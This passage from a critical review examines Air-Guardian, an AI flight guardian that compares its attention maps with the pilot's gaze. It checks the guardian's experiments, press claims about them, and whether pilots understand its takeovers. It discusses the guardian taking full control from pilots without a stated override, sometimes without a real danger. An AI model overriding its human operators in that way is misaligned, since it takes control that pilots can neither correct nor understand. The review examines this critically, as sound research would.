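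The drone results have a similar weakness. The guardian copies expert flights, so if the experts flew slowly, the drone slows down whenever the guardian has the controls. This alone may explain the lower top speed, and a speed limit on the pilot's joystick might have worked as well.

The choice of participants also limits how far the results apply to aviation. A guardian that flies better than a beginner can improve the beginner's flight even when it takes over for a bad reason. With a professional pilot, each unnecessary takeover gives control to a system that is no better and may be worse. The attention rule would therefore have to identify much more accurately when a takeover is needed, and neither experiment measured that accuracy.

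### Whether the guardian steps in earlier

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* suggests that comparing attention can "potentially identify risky actions much earlier" than a system that waits for an unsafe state. MIT News omitted "potentially" in its announcement, writing that Air-Guardian "identifies early signs of potential risks".

Neither experiment tested the claim that comparing attention lets the guardian take over earlier. Yin and colleagues show examples of the guardian taking over during a flight, but they don't compare its timing with that of another trigger. They could have used the simulator data to calculate when the attention rule and a distance rule would each have triggered a takeover before each crash or near miss in the unassisted rounds. If the attention rule usually came first by, say, two seconds, that would be good evidence for the claim.

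They would also need to count false alarms. A system that takes over too readily will act early before crashes but also interrupt many safe flights. The useful measure is how much extra warning time the attention rule gives at the same rate of unnecessary takeovers. Yin and colleagues report neither warning times nor false alarms.

### How the announcement describes the tests

MIT News mixes up the two experiments. It says that in "field tests" the pilot and the system worked from the same raw images, and that the researchers judged success by cumulative rewards and a shorter path to the waypoint. In the paper, the identical images and the rewards belong to the simulator experiment. The field test was the drone flight to the camping chair, and there the researchers measured top speed and the greatest deviation from a straight line, which is different from path length.

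According to the announcement, the guardian also lowered the "risk level" of flights and raised the success rate for reaching targets. "Risk level" is the paper's name for the collision rate in the simulator. The paper doesn't give a success rate for either experiment. The closest measure is the simulator reward, which combines waypoints with time in the air.

The press then repeated this version. New Atlas' *MIT system promotes AI from backup to co-pilot* opens with the workload in modern cockpits and the 2009 ditching of an airliner in the Hudson River, then describes "recent field tests" that reduced the risk level of "the test flight". The collisions Air-Guardian prevented were all in a simulator, but a reader could easily conclude that it had flown on a plane with a pilot on board.

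## Whether the pilot can see why the AI takes over

Pilots who lose the controls without knowing why may fight the system next time or switch it off. Air-Guardian's designers think attention maps can help prevent this. In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin and colleagues argue that the guardian's map shows which features of the scene most influence its commands. They write that this makes a mismatch with the pilot's gaze, and the takeover that follows, "readily interpretable", and suggest that pilots will trust the system more as a result.

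The trigger is easy to explain, which is true of few decisions that depend on a neural network. If a pilot asks after a flight why the guardian took over at a certain moment, the complete answer is two points on an image and the distance between them.

Hasani argued for liquid networks more broadly, telling VentureBeat that "you can't use normal black boxes" for safety-critical applications because people need to understand a system before they use it. He added that a network has to learn cause and effect, not just the statistical features of its images. In the MIT News announcement, he said that liquid networks ensure that the AI complements human judgment and doesn't merely replace it. Stephanie Gil, the outside commentator from Harvard, saw potential for "greater interpretability by human pilots" and thought that natural ways of communicating could make the AI easier to trust.

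For this to work, the guardian has to respond to the right parts of the scene, its attention map has to explain its commands, and the pilot has to understand the takeover. There is decent evidence that liquid networks are good at picking out a target. The evidence that the map explains a command is weaker, and there is no evidence about what Air-Guardian's pilots understood.

### Whether liquid networks respond to the right things

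Yin and colleagues trained a CfC and an LSTM on the same data and computed an attention map for each as the plane approached a waypoint. The waypoint stands out much more clearly in the CfC's map. But they show only this one example and don't explain how they chose it or how often other frames looked similar. A simple measure would have helped, such as the share of each map's brightness within ten pixels of the waypoint, averaged over a whole flight.

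For the more general claim, they rely on *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper by Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, which argued that liquid networks can learn the causal structure of a task. The paper addresses a real problem. If the target in every training flight is a red chair next to the same pine tree, a network can copy the expert perfectly by flying toward the tree, but it will fail as soon as someone moves the chair.

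Their argument borrows from dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. In a simple model of this kind, the state **x** changes according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = (A + I B)\,\mathbf{x} + C I$$

where *I* is now the input. *A* describes how the units affect each other without any input, *B* how the input changes those effects, and *C* how the input acts on the units directly. Vorbach and colleagues prove that a liquid network's differential equation has exactly one solution from any starting state, and that it has terms that play the roles of *B* and *C*. They conclude that the network is itself a dynamic causal model.

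The proof concerns the form of the equation rather than what the network has learned, so it applies even to an untrained network with random weights. It holds equally for a liquid network that flies to the pine tree and one that flies to the chair.

The condition is also easy to meet. Take an ordinary continuous-time network with a single unit:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + y, \qquad y = \tanh(ax + bI + c)$$

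This equation also has exactly one solution. Here *C* corresponds to *b*(1 − *y*²) and *B* to −2*aby*(1 − *y*²), and neither is normally zero. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The networks that Vorbach and colleagues explicitly rule out have no input in their equation, and for LSTMs they have no proof either way.

The guardian learned from recorded flights, so it could not take different actions and learn from the results. VentureBeat, however, reported that liquid networks can test counterfactual scenarios by interacting with their data.

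Flight tests are better evidence, because researchers can move the target. Chahine and colleagues trained several networks on flights toward targets in the woods, then had each one fly a drone to a red camping chair about 10 meters away. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 meters and kept the chair in the center of the image for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places: the training woods, a nearby part of the woods, a campus lawn with buildings in view, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red, as distractions.

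| Network | Training woods | Nearby woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

In both parts of the woods, the CfC succeeded in one more flight than the LSTM. It did better by a wider margin in the unfamiliar places, with 36 successes to the LSTM's 25 on the lawn and 27 to 11 on the patio. One would expect this if the CfC had learned to recognize the chair and the LSTM had partly learned to recognize the woods. In a separate test from 20 meters, about twice the training distance, the CfC reached the chair in nine flights out of ten and the LSTM in none.

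The NCP (neural circuit policy), a liquid network that still uses the differential equation, did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. This counts against the claim by Chahine and colleagues that both forms of liquid network, and no other networks, have this level of robustness. It also counts against the causal argument, because the 2021 proof covers the NCP's equation. The property in the proof is therefore probably not what helped the CfC on the lawn.

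Chahine and colleagues also computed attention maps. In their examples, the liquid networks' maps highlight the chair much more strongly from the start of the flight than the other networks' maps do. But data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training data, greatly improved every network's maps. A clean map therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the network, not just on its type.

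Air-Guardian's drone used a network from this line of work, so the flights are good evidence that its guardian could find a red chair. Yin and colleagues did not run a comparable test on the canyon guardian, which had to handle walls as well as waypoints.

Hasani still argues that liquid networks cope well with unfamiliar conditions. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, Hasani gave the example of rain hitting a self-driving car's camera. The image changes although the road is the same, and a liquid network adapts because it filters its input. Vorbach and colleagues had tested something similar with simulated drones, using 50 runs per condition. In heavy rain, the NCP reached a stationary target in 60% of runs and the LSTM in 4%. With a moving target, the gap was only 54% to 44%. (The NCP also did better at finding the stationary target in heavy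 rain than in clear weather, where it succeeded in 48% of runs, so a difference of ten points may well be chance.)

In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) measured how stable the maps are when the camera images are noisy. They trained nine types of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, to keep a car in its lane, then measured how similar each network's maps were with and without added noise. The most stable maps came from networks with two mechanisms, which they call liquid resistance and liquid capacitance. Networks with only liquid capacitance produced maps about as stable as those from LSTMs and other ordinary gated networks.

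The CfC was not among the nine, so these results don't apply directly to the guardian. The study also isn't fully independent, since Grosu developed liquid networks with Hasani, and the designs that did best came from Farsang and Grosu's own earlier work. Stability also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map that always lit up the top left corner would get a perfect score.

### Whether the map explains the command

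Because VisualBackProp leaves out the CfC, the guardian's map can show that the network responds strongly to a tree on the left, but not whether the drone is about to turn toward the tree or away from it. The map also covers only the current frame, while the CfC has a memory, so a rock that left the picture a second ago may still influence the steering without appearing on the map.

Chahine and colleagues saw this gap in their own flights. In some, the LSTM's convolutional layers detected the chair, but the drone failed to fly to it. They suspect that either something in the surroundings distracted the network or its recurrent part didn't make proper use of what the convolutional part had found. They report a "stronger alignment" between the two parts in liquid networks, but they infer this from the fact that those networks flew better and don't measure it separately.

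A map can also fail to show what guides a network. In the 2021 simulations, Vorbach and colleagues found that only the NCP's maps highlighted the stationary target. Yet in clear weather the CT-GRU, a continuous-time network that isn't liquid, reached that target in 20 of 50 runs, compared with 24 for the NCP. Something in the image presumably guided the CT-GRU on those 20 flights.

An experiment at NVIDIA gives the best reason to take the maps seriously anyway. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning...*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering of PilotNet, a network that drives a car. They shifted those regions sideways in 200 road images, leaving the rest in place, and the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

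This is a causal test because it changes part of the image and records the effect on the command. It also covers the whole network, including the layers that VisualBackProp leaves out. But PilotNet has no memory and computes each steering angle from a single image. Bojarski and colleagues also extended the highlighted regions by an experimentally chosen 30 pixels, so they moved more of the image than the map had marked.

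Yin and colleagues could run the same test on the guardian by replaying a canyon flight, shifting the highlighted region in the last second of frames, and checking whether the steering changes more than it does when the background is shifted equally. It would be especially useful to test both the CfC and the LSTM, because a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. An LSTM's map may have many highlights because the network really does use many features.

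If the guardian passed, a pilot could trust the map to show which object the command depends on, but would still have to guess why the plane was turning left.

### What the pilot understands

Yin and colleagues don't report measuring whether participants understood the takeovers, trusted the system or felt surprised when they lost the controls. The researchers themselves found the guardian's maps easy to interpret, but they don't describe showing them to participants during a flight.

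Hasani and colleagues illustrate interpretability with a moment when the waypoint is bright in the guardian's map and the pilot is looking at it too. Because the two agree, the pilot would keep control. In discussing mismatches, they write that the human pilot decided mainly on the basis of "environmental constraints", such as the canyon walls, while the guardian balanced these against the waypoints. So the guardian may sometimes have taken over because a pilot was watching the walls. A pilot who is busy avoiding a crash may not easily understand why.

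A pilot can't conclude from a takeover that there is any danger, because the takeover rule doesn't check whether the AI has found something that needs immediate attention. VentureBeat incorrectly says that Air-Guardian makes this check after detecting a mismatch.

Pilots may even have found it hard to tell when the guardian was flying. According to MIT News, feedback suggested that an indicator such as a bar might make this more intuitive, and the interface needs more work before wide adoption. A bar would show when the guardian is flying but not why it took over. The guardian also takes over when the pilot is looking somewhere else, so the pilot could miss any visual signal, including an explanation drawn on the forward view. A sound or a vibration in the joystick might announce the takeover better.

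Gaze is also an imperfect sign of attention. People can look at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, and they can notice things at the edge of their vision. Air-Guardian could therefore leave the controls with a pilot who is looking at a hill but hasn't noticed it, or take over from a pilot who has noticed the hill without looking directly at it.

Air-Guardian's developers could learn from how Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a gaze-based system in *Eyes on the Mission*. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training programs, played a mission commander supervising three simulated drone operators and protecting a convoy in hostile territory. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they missed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, for 3 seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a color or made a box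 blink. It did nothing if they were already looking at the right area. Each participant completed one trial with these cues and one without, in balanced order, and wasn't told which was which.

They scored each trial from 0 to 100, based on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the participant's reports of late air strikes. Overall, scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the improvement was clear only among people who started without them. Those who started with the cues showed no significant difference (p = 0.770).

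Jei and colleagues suggest that people benefited most when they had both practice and the cues. Adding the two effects together would produce the same pattern. If the cues and practice each add 5 points, people who get the cues second score 10 points higher with them, while people who get the cues first score the same in both trials, because practice adds 5 points to the trial without cues. Jei and colleagues could see this pattern because they balanced the order of the trials and reported it.

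The cues didn't improve everything. When participants returned from an interruption, they made their first decision no faster with the cues than without them. And 88% of the participants didn't notice the cues, even though scores had improved. (That leaves three people, and Jei and colleagues quote exactly three who remembered the messages or found them useful.)

So a system can improve people's results even if they don't understand what it does or notice it. The lower crash rate with Air-Guardian is therefore no evidence that its pilots understood the takeovers. Not noticing a hint does little harm, but a pilot who doesn't notice a takeover may keep pushing a joystick that no longer controls the plane.

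The eye-tracking data give another reason not to treat gaze as attention. Participants looked at the convoy's health bar for a median of 19 seconds in the trial without cues and 13 seconds with them. Jei and colleagues think participants checked it more without cues because the convoy was doing worse. A long look at the right place can mean that someone is struggling, but under Air-Guardian's rule, it is a reason to leave the pilot in control.

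Researchers could test whether pilots understand Air-Guardian's takeovers by pausing the simulator after some of them and asking the pilot who is flying and why. They could also show pilots new scenes and ask whether the guardian would take over. If pilots who had seen the maps predicted this better than pilots who had seen only a bar, the maps would be useful explanations. Some pilots should get maps from the wrong moments as a control, since a convincing picture might increase trust without improving understanding.

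A version that highlights what the pilot may have missed and leaves the controls alone would also be worth testing. It would be closer to Hasani's description of an AI that complements human judgment than the system Yin and colleagues tested. Their system replaced the pilot's command completely during a takeover, and they don't mention an override. If a pilot looks away from the center of the guardian's map for a good reason, the guardian keeps flying even if the pilot understands why it took over.
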